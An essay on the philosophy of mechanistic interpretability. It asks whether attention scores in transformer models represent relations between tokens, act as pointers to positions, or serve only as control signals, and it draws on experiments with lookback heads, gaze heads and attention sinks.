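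Attention scores are more flexible than the definition in one respect, because they don't require two vectors to be exactly equal. Suppose bordering were linearly encoded. Spain borders France, so $L_r$ would send Spain to the same vector as $R_r$ sends France. Germany borders both France and Poland, so $L_r$ would send Germany to that vector too, and $R_r$ would send Poland there. The definition would then imply that Spain borders Poland, which is false. A head only has to score related pairs higher than unrelated ones, so it can represent bordering without this mistake. It can also track a symmetric relation, as the contact heads in protein models do.

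### Computing a relation without representing it

An attention head computes how well a query matches a key, but the resulting score might not represent that match. It might merely let information through, as a lock does when it opens for a key of the right shape. The lock in a sense tests a relation between the key and its own pins, but no part of it represents the fact that they match.

Work on alternative designs gives this objection some support. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) calls ordinary attention "sensory" because a head retrieves only features of individual tokens. The score determines the selection, but the head does not retrieve the relation behind it. Altabaa and Lafferty's Dual Attention Transformer therefore adds relational heads, which select tokens in the usual way but retrieve a vector describing how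 the two tokens are related, with a tag that identifies the source. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes language models in which a half or a quarter of the heads are relational. If ordinary heads already gave later layers explicit descriptions of relations, there would be less reason to add relational ones.

Giunti and Garavaglia's semantics also supports this conclusion. On their interpretation, the head's output describes the receiving token in terms of the properties that the value vectors stand for. The property that the scores measure determines how much each value contributes, but is not itself part of that description.

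However, the relation can reach later layers without being written into a value vector. Each head has its own output matrix, which writes to particular directions in the residual stream. If a head attends only when two things match, as the concordance heads do, then anything written in those directions is a sign of a match. A lock differs in this respect, because the fit of the key gives no further information to whoever comes through the door.

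So the objection succeeds against some heads but fails against others, including the concordance heads. We can't yet settle it for the same-set head, because we don't know whether later layers use its output as a sign that two things don't belong together or just use the information about Tokyo.

### The other tokens in the row

Softmax compares each score with the others, so the weight on a token can change while its relation to the receiving token stays the same. The same-set head shows how much of that relation the weights can obscure. Suppose the query and key lengths are such that a cosine of 1 would give a score of 5. A French city then scores −2.35 for "France" and a foreign city scores 0.05. With no other tokens in the row, the weights are as follows.

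| Five cities in the list | Weight on each French city | Weight on each foreign city |
|---|---|---|
| Four French, one foreign | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| All French | 0.20 | – |
| All foreign | – | 0.20 |

The last two lists produce the same weights, even though every city in one belongs to France and no city in the other does, so no later process could tell the lists apart by their weights alone.

One reply is that the content is comparative, so the difference between Tokyo's score and Lyon's represents that Lyon belongs to France more than Tokyo does. This content still involves a relation between two things, a place and a country. The difference in scores represents how two cases of that relation differ, much as a pair of scales shows the difference between two weights without showing either weight.

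Real texts also contain words other than the cities. If we add one token that always scores 0, then with five French cities each city gets 0.06 of the attention and the added token gets 0.68. With five foreign cities, each city gets 0.17 and the added token gets 0.16. The added token provides a fixed reference point, which makes the two lists easy to tell apart. So a score can represent a relation between two tokens, provided that another score in the row stays fixed. Whether one does will vary with the head and the text, and it is awkward for the content of a representation to depend on that.

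Giunti and Garavaglia avoid the problem by holding that softmax changes a score's value but not its interpretation. For "She", from the point of view of "Maria", both the score of 2 and the weight of 0.67 are values of the same property. Adding Clara's name to the text lowers the weight to 0.40 but leaves the score at 2. Their framework allows one property to have different values for one token at different stages of processing. But then it doesn't determine which value "She" ought to have, and a theory of error would have to.

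### Several grounds for one score

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", two kinds of match raised the scores that led it back to the first "Sue". In outline, the contributions that Kamath and colleagues found looked like this:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature "token after Mary" | Feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | large | small |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | small | large |

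If the head responded to only one overall kind of match, each entry in the table would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. No choice of numbers can produce the table's pattern of large entries on one diagonal and small ones on the other. The table therefore has a rank of at least two, which here means at least two independent matches. Kamath and colleagues add that even this picture dramatically oversimplifies what they found.

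But softmax receives only the total. A score of 2.5 could come from the repeated name, from the match between two relatives' names, or from some of each, and the model's later steps can't distinguish these cases. Anyone who claims that the score represents a relation has to specify which one, and it seems that nothing in the later processing could give a reason to choose one over the other.

A score could have a single content even if it has two grounds, as a fire alarm does. Some fire alarms respond to either smoke or heat, and people who hear the siren don't know which triggered it. The siren still has a definite content, because smoke and heat are both signs of fire, and fire is what makes it useful to leave the building. Scores combine evidence in a similar way. If the repeated name adds 1.5 to a token's score and the match between relatives adds 1, they multiply its weight relative to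 a token with neither by about 4.5 and 2.7, or by about 12 together. Independent pieces of evidence for one conclusion multiply its odds in the same way. The obvious candidate for the score's content is that "Sue" comes next.

Luger and colleagues found that the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" also handles plain repetition. In a text with two occurrences of "I'm", it attends from the second to whatever followed the first. They found other heads that match words with their translations, with their opposites, or with words in the same place in another list. In the case of "gleam", the loose matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. Once the head has attended to the line break, the OV circuit mainly promotes another line break, just as it would if "dream" itself had been repeated.

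The head's consumer therefore gets the same instruction whether the two words rhyme or are identical. On a consumer-based theory, the score's content must explain success in both cases. It could be, for example, that what followed the earlier word will also follow the current one. Rhyme helps explain how the head arrives at the score, but it is not part of what the score represents. The same is true of the repetition of Aunt Mary's name.

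Someone who prefers the relational reading can still call this a relation, since it connects an earlier token with the present one. But it is much less specific than "refers to" or "rhymes with", and it is the same for every head that copies what it finds. With "Sue" and the line break, the score conveys little more than which token to copy. The concordance heads support a more specific relation, because whether a colour fits a fruit itself affects the answer.

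## Does a score point to a position without describing it?

A score that indicates little more than which token to copy resembles a pointing finger. Someone who points at a house and says "that one" picks it out without mentioning its colour, its owner or even that it is a house. On the pointer reading, attention scores pick out positions in a text in the same way.

### Pointing with words and with the eyes

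"I", "here" and "that" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on the context of use. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in them, character and content. The character of "I" is a fixed rule, roughly that the word refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what the rule picks out on a given occasion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "I am hungry" is about Mary when she says it and about John when he does. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) explain in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* that, on Kaplan's theory, a word like "that" has no content except the thing it refers to, and doesn't describe that thing.

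The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001) that vision needs a similar device. A visual index directly connects an element of a visual representation to a thing in the world, which lets a person refer to the thing without first classifying it. According to *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)*, people have only about four or five indexes. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people keep track of several moving objects among others that look exactly the same, so they can't be using colour or shape. Raftopoulos and Müller conclude that people can single out an object and follow it before they identify what it is.

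Computers use pointers too. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) imagine a video game in which bees chase a penguin. The program stores each bee's weight, speed and number of stripes in its own section of memory. A separate cell, labelled "the-bee-chasing-me", holds only the address of the section for the nearest bee. When another bee becomes the nearest, the program changes that one address without copying any of the bee's properties. They suggest that eye movements work in much the same way. When a person looks at a block, "the block I'm looking at" is, for a moment, all the brain needs to guide the hand.

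None of these works applies Kaplan's distinction to attention heads, but a mapping is easy to construct. The head's learned matrices are the rule, the text is the context, and the position that receives the most attention is the referent. The same matrices select "Maria" in "Maria sang. She" and "Clara" in "Clara sang. She", just as "I" refers to different people depending on who says it.

This mapping doesn't prove much, because it also fits a thermostat. A thermostat follows a fixed rule that gives different results in different rooms, but nobody would call its setting an indexical. A head points only if some state in the model picks out an item without containing the item's properties, and the model uses that state to retrieve those properties. Researchers have looked for such a state in several recent experiments.

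### Moving a pointer to another text

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. On their account, the model marks each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second. To answer, the model works out the ordering ID of the right drink and then uses it to look up the drink's name, a step they call a lookback. The ID at the end of the question is the pointer, the matching ID at the drink's token is the address, and the drink's name is the payload.

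To test this account, they ran the model on two stories and copied its state at the final token from one run into the other. The story that received the copy mentioned beer first and coffee second, and its right answer was "coffee". The story that supplied the copy introduced its characters and objects in the opposite order and had different drinks, so its right answer, "tea", came first. If the copied state contained the name of a drink, the model should now answer "tea". If it contained a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

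Copying the state from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying it from a layer after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Attention heads therefore seem to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56, replacing it with the drink's name.

Of all the experiments on attention, this one comes closest to showing an indexical. The copied state contained nothing about either drink, but it picked out tea in one story and beer in the other, as "I" picks out Mary or John depending on who says it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warn that codes of this kind may store information "not by value, but by reference". A researcher looking for features with recognisable meanings could find a code for "second" and have no idea what it is for.

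Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found similar codes for places in images, and they note the parallel with Pylyshyn's visual indexes. They showed Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, four coloured shapes in a two-by-two grid and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one of them. They suspected that the key for each part of the image is the sum of a code for its place and a code for what is there:

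$$k_A = p_A + f_A, \qquad k_B = p_B + f_B$$

Averaging the difference between the keys at places $A$ and $B$ over many images cancels the objects' features and leaves $D = p_B - p_A$. Adding $D$ to the keys at $A$ gives $p_B + f_A$, and subtracting it from the keys at $B$ gives $p_A + f_B$, so each object keeps its own features but has the other's address.

When Assouel and colleagues made this swap in layers 21 to 28, where heads fetch the colours, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. Since the feature part of each key was unchanged, the heads must have relied on place. The swap worked far less well in the earlier layers or in all layers at once, possibly because earlier layers use the same place codes to find the shape named in the sentence, so two swaps partly cancel.

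In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced a sequence of such steps in the newer Qwen3-VL. Each image was a strip of panels, with a shape and a letter in every panel, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" As in the lookback study, they copied states between runs on different images and questions. They chose the images so that a copied request, a copied place and a copied letter would each lead to a different answer.

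At the token just before the answer, the state in layers 23 to 29 encoded the position of the panel that held the answer. When this state was copied from a run on another image, the model still read a letter from its own image, but from the panel that held the answer in the other image. Thirty-two attention heads, called "gaze heads", follow this pointer. Replacing only their queries redirected the answer to the other panel in 74.0% of cases, while replacing the queries of randomly chosen heads never did. Replacing only the value vectors that the gaze heads read from the image changed the letter but not the panel in 93.7% of cases. The queries therefore selected the panel, and the values supplied its letter.

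The model has other sources for the letter besides the gaze heads. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached tokens earlier in the prompt.

### Pointing to the wrong place

A pointing finger can pick out the wrong house, although it can't be false. When Llama-3-70B answered "beer" to a question about the coffee, a pointer inside the model was wrong in this way. It pointed to the first drink when the question called for the second. The high score between that pointer and the address of the first drink was still correct as a match, because a pointer to the first drink should match that address.

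Models also make such mistakes when researchers don't induce them. Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to complete a description of an image by naming the one object not yet mentioned. With nine objects that all differed in colour and shape, the model was right 99% of the time. When the objects shared colours and shapes, accuracy fell to 89%, and the residual stream's codes for place were weaker. With sixteen objects, the same change lowered accuracy from 79% to 59%.

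The researchers then replaced the model's state at the final token with the average state from the easier images with the same target place. Accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and to 70% with sixteen, recovering about half of the accuracy the model had lost. So weak pointers probably cause many of these errors, though what weakens them is unknown.

Softmax arithmetic suggests why a weak pointer does more harm in an image with many objects. Suppose each object takes up one position, a strong pointer gives the right position a score of 4, a weak pointer gives it a score of 2, and every other position scores 0.

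| Objects in the image | Weight on the right place with a strong pointer | With a weak pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

With a weak pointer and sixteen objects, two thirds of what the head fetches comes from the wrong places.

Pointing errors can also make a model skip or repeat items in a list. When a question in Gandikota and colleagues' experiment had several answers, Qwen3-VL kept a "cursor", a code for the panel it had reached in the list. It set the cursor by finding the panel that held the letter it had just written. The researchers made the heads that find this panel read keys from an image in which the letter was one panel further to the right, and the model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. When they stopped the comma after a letter from attending to that letter, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. Similar errors may sometimes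 cause models to repeat or omit objects in long descriptions.

### The query or the row of weights?

In these experiments, the pointer is a state at the receiving token, first in the residual stream and then in the query. The address is in the key. The head then compares the query with the key to produce a score.

An attention score may be like the match between a cloakroom ticket and a hook. A ticket numbered 41 points to hook 41, and the attendant checks the hooks until the numbers match. The attendant needs the match to find the coat, but the match doesn't point to the hook as the ticket does. If this comparison is right, something else in the attention head is a pointer, but the score is not.

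Someone who thinks the pointing happens closer to the scores could reply that a ticket in a pocket doesn't pick anything out, and that only the weights, taken together, determine which position supplies the information. This reply is strongest when applied to a single row of the attention pattern, because no step in the head uses more than one row at once.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, texts like this one: Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy; swap the items of Box S and Box R; which item does Box R contain? The answer is the sock. The model seems to apply the swap only when it processes the question, rather than updating the boxes' contents when it reads about the swap. It then links Box R to what Box S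 had and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

Oh and Demberg identified a small group of heads that help to select the right place. They took these heads' attention weights at the final token of a second text, in which the answer was the first item in the list, and imposed them on the first text. They changed nothing else in the first run. The model's preference for "rabbit", the first item in the first text, rose by 6.79, measured in the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. In a control experiment, the second text had different items but the same arrangement, so the imposed weights selected the same place as before. The preference for the second text's answer then rose by only 0.26, which indicates that the weights had transferred a place but not an item.

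So a change to the weights alone can redirect the model. But we would expect the same result if the query is the pointer and the weights are a later step in following it. An attendant pushed towards the wrong hook will bring back the wrong coat, even if the ticket has the right number. In this case the weights also had their effect through another pointer. According to Oh and Demberg, the heads in this group fetch a code for the right item, and that code shapes the queries of later heads, which fetch the item's name.

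The two views differ more clearly on what happens when someone changes queries and keys separately. Oh and Demberg estimated the direction in which a query changes when the model needs one item's code instead of another's, and did the same for keys. They then shifted queries, keys or both along these directions. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention on the new target to attention on the old one.

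| What they shifted | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Query or keys in a random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |

In the Gemma model, shifting the query made the ratio about 14 times as large, and shifting the keys had a similar effect. Shifting both together had almost no effect, as we would expect if they still matched. This is strong evidence that the score results from matching a pointer with an address.

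A larger Gemma model showed the same pattern as the smaller one, but weakly. In the Llama model, however, shifting the queries had no more effect than a random change, while shifting the keys still moved attention, even when the queries shifted too. There is as yet no evidence that this model's queries point to a position. They may still contain a pointer, because the method detects only codes that add to a vector in a simple way, and Oh and Demberg acknowledge that it could miss others.

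Even in Qwen3-VL, the queries don't fully determine the answer, because something else keeps the model from returning to a finished panel. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the gaze heads' queries with ones for a panel whose letter the model had already written, the answer moved to that panel in only 0.6% of cases, compared with 88.2% for a panel the model had not yet used.

A consumer-based theory therefore gives the reply some support. The part of the head that fetches and uses values responds to the row of weights, and would respond the same way if a different query and set of keys had produced that row. But a row can also change with little effect on the model's answer. When Oh and Demberg shifted only the keys of the box labels in the Gemma model, attention moved nearly as far as before, but the answer hardly changed.

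The query seems a better candidate for the pointer than the row of scores when swapping queries alone redirects the head. Of the two, only the query could be right or wrong before the head attends to any position. If researchers find no pointer in the query, the row may be the best candidate left. A single score doesn't point to a position on either view, because only the differences between scores affect where the head attends.

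### Weights on many positions

Softmax gives some weight to every position, so a score doesn't pick out one position the way a finger points at one house. The weight on "Maria" was 0.67, and it sounds odd to say that "She" points 67% at "Maria".

Some of this spread is harmless. Each shape in Assouel and colleagues' images covered four patches, and each patch has its own position in the model, so a head has to attend to several positions to pick out one object. Pointing with a finger is also imprecise, but a listener can usually find the intended house.

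Language also has plural pointing words, such as "those". In Gandikota and colleagues' lists, the model first marks every panel that contains the requested shape. A simple classifier predicted from the model's state at the comma, with 99.3% accuracy, whether a given panel was among them. One could say the model is pointing at all these panels together.

However, a head that attends equally to two panels fetches a blend of their letters. If the value vectors for the letters E and U are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it fetches (0.5, 0.5), which is neither letter. A pointer in a computer program never returns a blend of two memory cells. Qwen3-VL largely avoids the problem by choosing the next panel before the gaze heads read anything. By layer 20, a classifier could identify that panel every time. The plural marking thus belongs to an earlier stage, and the heads that fetch the letters need a single target.

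Unequal weights are harder to explain as pointing. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank two positions, and the output depends on the proportions, whereas "those" refers to several houses without ranking them. A head that regularly blends values in this way is computing an average, which is poorly described as pointing.

An experimenter could test whether a particular head points to one position or blends several by setting its largest weight to one and the rest to zero. If the model performs as well as before, the smaller weights were only imprecision, and the head can count as pointing. If performance drops, the model was using the blend. The result will probably vary between heads. The test is also of little use for heads that send most of their attention to a token with no useful information.

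### Heads that search by description

Many attention heads seem to select positions by their content, much as a cloakroom attendant can find a coat from a description instead of a ticket. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant, and another attends to a line that rhymes. This seems to conflict with the pointer reading, on which a score doesn't describe what is at a position.

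Gandikota and colleagues studied both kinds of search in one model. Before the gaze heads act, sixteen other heads, called binding heads, determine which panel the question is about. The researchers replaced the queries of the eight heads with the most effect at this stage, changing the requested shape from the star to the heart. The model then answered with the letter in the heart in its own image in 81.0% of cases. In a similar experiment on the keys, the model searched for the right shape but used the layout of the other image in 83.1% of cases. These heads therefore search by description, matching a requested shape with panels that contain it.

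The binding heads found the panel by its star but passed only its location to the later heads. When the binding heads were given value vectors from a different image with the panel in the same place, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases.

Philosophers of reference disagree about whether a description may help pick out the referent. Ballard and colleagues allow it. They describe a program that learned to pick up a green block from under another block. It first looks at something green, which directs its gaze to the right place, and later steps can refer to whatever is there. Raftopoulos and Müller want at least the most basic kind of reference to work without descriptions, because a description is itself a representation and they are trying to explain how representations connect with the world. They also point out that "the largest house in town" may refer to a different house next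 year, while "that house" refers to whichever house the speaker singled out.

Moving an object can distinguish the two kinds of head. If the star moves to another panel, the binding heads' highest scores should follow it, while the gaze heads' scores should stay on the old position unless something updates their queries. The pointer reading therefore fits the gaze heads but not the binding heads, whose scores depend on what a panel contains. It also doesn't fit the heads that attend to rhymes or relevant content, though what those heads retrieve may sometimes serve as a pointer for other heads.

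A strict follower of Pylyshyn could object that the gaze heads use a description too, because being second in the strip is a property of a panel, just as being green is a property of a block. People in the tracking experiments can follow an object as its location changes, so a visual index can't be a code for a location. The objection seems correct, which means that place codes and ordering IDs resemble visual indexes only in part. But the pointer reading requires only that the pointer leave out what is stored at the position. A code for "second" does leave that out, just as a street address gives a house's location without describing the house.

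### Does an address mean anything outside the machine?

The address 1000 in the penguin game refers to a memory cell, which is part of the computer. If pointers in a transformer refer only to positions in the model's own computation, they may have a kind of content, but not the kind that theories of mental representation are meant to explain.

*On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) distinguishes internal semantics, which stays within a system, from external semantics, which relates the system to the world. Any computer that fetches data from memory has states that stand for memory cells in the internal sense, whether or not the data are about anything.

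In *Computation without Representation* (2008), Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a state is computational because of its function in a mechanism, which one can specify without mentioning meaning. His *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) gives the example of a computer that alphabetizes meaningless strings of letters. Rescorla, in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, agrees with him, against Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Piccinini doesn't discuss attention, but his argument applies to it directly. One can fully explain how a query matches a key without saying that either is about anything, so calling them "pointer" and "address" doesn't settle whether they have content beyond the model.

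It doesn't show that they lack such content, either. Piccinini thinks most computations do manipulate representations, and that explaining how they do so is a separate task.

Some of the experiments suggest that the codes are purely internal. Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the model's states at only the sentence about who can see whom, or only the question, did not change the answer, but replacing them at both did. The researchers infer that the two places hold copies of one code, and that the lookup fails when the copies differ. A cloakroom could likewise replace its numbers with colours if it changed both tickets and hooks. But an arbitrary code can still have external content. Paul Revere's lanterns, for example, signalled which route the British were taking.

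The lookback experiment is more informative, because its two stories mention the drinks in different orders. The pointer that Prakash and colleagues found led to the first drink in whichever story they put it in. A pointer to the drink that a character has in mind should not depend on that order, so this pointer seems to refer to a place in a sequence of words rather than to a drink.

The text and the strip of panels are also outside the model. An ordering ID that picks out the first drink in the model's memory also picks out the first drink named on the page, because the model stores one entry for each drink named. This correspondence is so reliable that no experiment so far has separated the two.

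What a pointer refers to doesn't determine whether it is the right pointer to use. In Oh and Demberg's texts, the word "sock" stays in the same position while a swap in the story puts the sock in Box R. A pointer to that word is therefore the wrong way to answer a question about Box R before the swap and the right way after it. By itself the pointer amounts to "that one", which is neither true nor false. Combined with a question about Box R, it gives an answer that is correct only if the sock is in Box R. A teleosemantic theory could base external content on this, if training kept the mechanism because it selected the right items. The content would then belong to the pointer and the question together.

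Content that points without describing might still be marginal. In *Deictic codes for embodied language*, a reply to Ballard and colleagues, Glenberg (1997) objected that abstract pointers are not typical of the representations cognition uses. Some philosophers go further and treat even a visual index as a purely causal link with no content.

A video of moving objects would be a better test than any experiment so far. A researcher could show a model two identical red squares, with a caption that singles one out before they trade places. If the pointer stayed on the original place in the frame, an internal reading would be enough to explain the result. If it followed the square, the model would be tracking a thing in the scene, as people do with identical objects.

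## Is a score only a control signal?

On the control reading, an attention score only sets how much of a value vector reaches another position, so it can't pick out the wrong place as a pointer can. The vector at "Maria" may carry the information that Maria is a woman, while the score of 2 only explains why so much of that vector reaches "She". This reading would fit the finding that many heads work almost as well with constant attention patterns, since the amount passed along doesn't always need to change with the input.

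### Relaying a cause

The philosopher William Ramsey offers a principle that supports this reading. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he asks anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain what it does beyond responding to one thing and causing another. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round. The pin's position correlates almost perfectly with trigger pulls, and the gun depends on that correlation, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, because it only relays a cause.

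An attention score looks a lot like a firing pin, because we can describe every step of the process without mentioning Maria. The query and the key determine the score, the scores in the row determine the weight, and the weight multiplies a vector.

Dretske would have disagreed. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools and closes the furnace's circuit. For Dretske, the strip represents the temperature because someone installed it to close the circuit at the right temperature. Ramsey replies that choosing a part because it responds reliably only gives you a reliable relay. If Ramsey is right, a head's training history can't turn its scores into representations, because training also selects matrices for responding reliably.

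Ramsey does accept some inner states as representations, including maps, models, and the inputs and outputs of a smaller task inside a larger one. For example, we can explain how a machine multiplies by repeated addition only if its adder produces sums. A score could qualify in this way when a head performs a recognisable step in a longer task. The concordance heads are good candidates, since checking whether a colour fits a banana is a natural step in answering the question.

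### The same arithmetic for every text

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) gives a reason to doubt another argument for the control reading. The argument is that softmax and the weighted sum process every text the same way, so what the text is about seems to make no difference to them.

Shea calls a step in a computation content-specific if it tends to lead from truths to truths only because of the particular contents involved. Moving directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific because it relies on a fact about dogs and doesn't carry over to parrots. Moving from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific because the same procedure works for any animal and any property.

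One of Shea's examples of the second kind closely resembles an attention head. Some game-playing systems store every situation they have encountered and the reward that followed. The system compares a new situation with each stored one, then averages the stored rewards, giving more weight to those from more similar situations. In an attention head, the query would correspond to the new situation, the keys to the stored situations and the values to the rewards. The system measures similarity the same way for all situations, but Shea stresses that it compares particular situations, which already have content, rather than blank variables.

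A uniform procedure can operate on states that have content. This removes one argument for reading the score as only a control signal, but it doesn't establish whether the score is itself a representation. The distinction is about how a system processes its states and doesn't determine which states have content.

The distinction also separates some heads from others. An induction head applies one rule to any token that has occurred before, which is close to Shea's non-content-specific computation. He also places components that attend to grammatical objects, or that track which words refer to the same thing, towards the non-content-specific end. By contrast, the same-set suppression head gives Lyon a low score from "France" and Tokyo a higher one, and how it treats France and Lyon doesn't determine how it should treat Peru and Lima. A defender of the control reading can say that the knowledge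 about cities lies in the matrices and that the score only passes on the result, but that would make the score the least interesting part of the head.

### Heads that attend to nothing

The best evidence for the control reading comes from attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a sink as a disproportionate amount of attention on a few uninformative tokens. In language models, this attention usually goes to the first token, which is often a marker that begins every text.

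Sinks are very common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. In the Llama 3.1 family, these made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the largest.

The first position carries very little information about the rest of the text, because in a left-to-right model it receives nothing from later tokens. Its value vector also tends to be very short. A head that puts nearly all its weight there therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

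Softmax encourages attention sinks because a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its full weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one kind of task requires a sink. The model has to output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If the head gives real weight to an ordinary token at a position without a trigger, the value matrix must shrink that token's vector to almost nothing to keep the output near zero. But then the head can't include the token in the average when the trigger comes. A model with one attention layer must therefore put nearly all the weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. With more layers, at least one of them must do this at some position. If the model replaces softmax with a function that can return zero for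 every token, it can solve the task without a sink.

A little algebra shows how closely a sink resembles a valve. Call the sink token 0 and treat its value vector as zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that one can then rewrite the head's output as

$$o_i = g_i \sum_{j\ge 1} r_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad g_i = 1 - w_{i0} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m_i - s_{i0})}}, \qquad m_i = \ln\sum_{j\ge 1} e^{s_{ij}}$$

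Here $g_i$ is the total weight that doesn't go to the sink, and $r_{ij}$ is token $j$'s share of that weight. Since $g_i$ multiplies the whole output, it works as a gate.

In "Maria sang. She", the exponentials of the three scores add up to 11.11. If we put a marker with a score of 5 in front of the text, $g$ is 0.07, and the output shrinks from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.05, 0.02). If Maria's score then rises from 2 to 7, $g$ rises to 0.88, and the marker no longer suppresses most of the output.

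Researchers disagree about why models need to switch heads off so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from mixing too much. In Gemma 7B, changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors far more when the researchers had removed the marker at the start. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks help some heads ignore distant text. In their seven-billion-parameter models, trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, 46% of heads had a sink when every position counted towards the loss, compared with 1.2% when only positions after the first 2,048 did. In both accounts, the weight on the first token regulates how much information tokens receive from one another.

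The token can matter a great deal even though it carries no information about the text. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a fixed marker at the start of every text. Leaving it out after training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, enough to make a working language model nearly useless. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is compatible with many individual sink heads being expendable. Some of these heads are inactive only on certain kinds of text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on text from Wikipedia. Setting its output to zero did not change the loss on that text, but it might on computer code.

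### Giving the head a proper valve

If heads use sinks as makeshift valves to limit their output, the sinks should disappear when the heads get a dedicated gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the residual stream at the receiving token. The table compares several versions (lower perplexity is better).

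| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One number for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One number for each head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Numbers shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Numbers that don't depend on the text | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Numbers that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

In the last row, a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged, as we would expect if the sink serves to close the head. To reduce the sink, the gate also has to be specific to the head and respond to the text. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own models. Gates that respond to the text cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, at about the same perplexity, while gates with fixed settings left it above 41%.

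Gates have other benefits. They reduced the largest activations in the model from 1,053 to 94. On a test of texts with 128,000 tokens, the gated model of Qiu and colleagues scored 58.8, while the ordinary one scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and doesn't cover the designs that companies now use for longer texts.

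Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a sink mainly rescales what the other tokens contribute. When they capped the extreme activations that go with sinks, training collapsed in an ordinary model at a cap of 100, but a gated model could train with a cap of 10. So the rescaling is important, and a model can do it in more than one way.

The control reading looks right for the weight on a sink, but it is much less clear that it extends to the other weights. An ordinary head uses one row of scores to settle both how much to pass on and where to take it from. A gated head has separate numbers for how much, so its scores mainly settle where, which fits reading them as pointers or as relations between tokens. The better the gate works, the less the scores serve to control the amount passed on.

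Sinks even support the relational reading in one respect, because they can supply the fixed reference point that a score needs to mean anything on its own. The head acts only when other tokens score high enough relative to the sink. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens are nearly the same from one text to another, although the sink's score still depends on the query.

### Sinks that pass something on

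Only some sinks act as off switches. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied models that process images, where many patches of an image often attend to a single position. In some heads, the value vector at that position is less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to it does almost nothing. In others, the vector has a normal length and the head broadcasts it, adding it to every patch in different amounts. The two kinds of head look identical in a plot of attention weights.

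The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the value vectors. When a sink worked as an off switch, setting its value vector to zero changed little, but replacing it with an ordinary one caused a lot of disruption. For a broadcasting sink, setting the vector to zero substantially changed the model's later states. Gates also had opposite effects on the two kinds. In one model, they eliminated the off switches, which had occurred 0.25 times per image, but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

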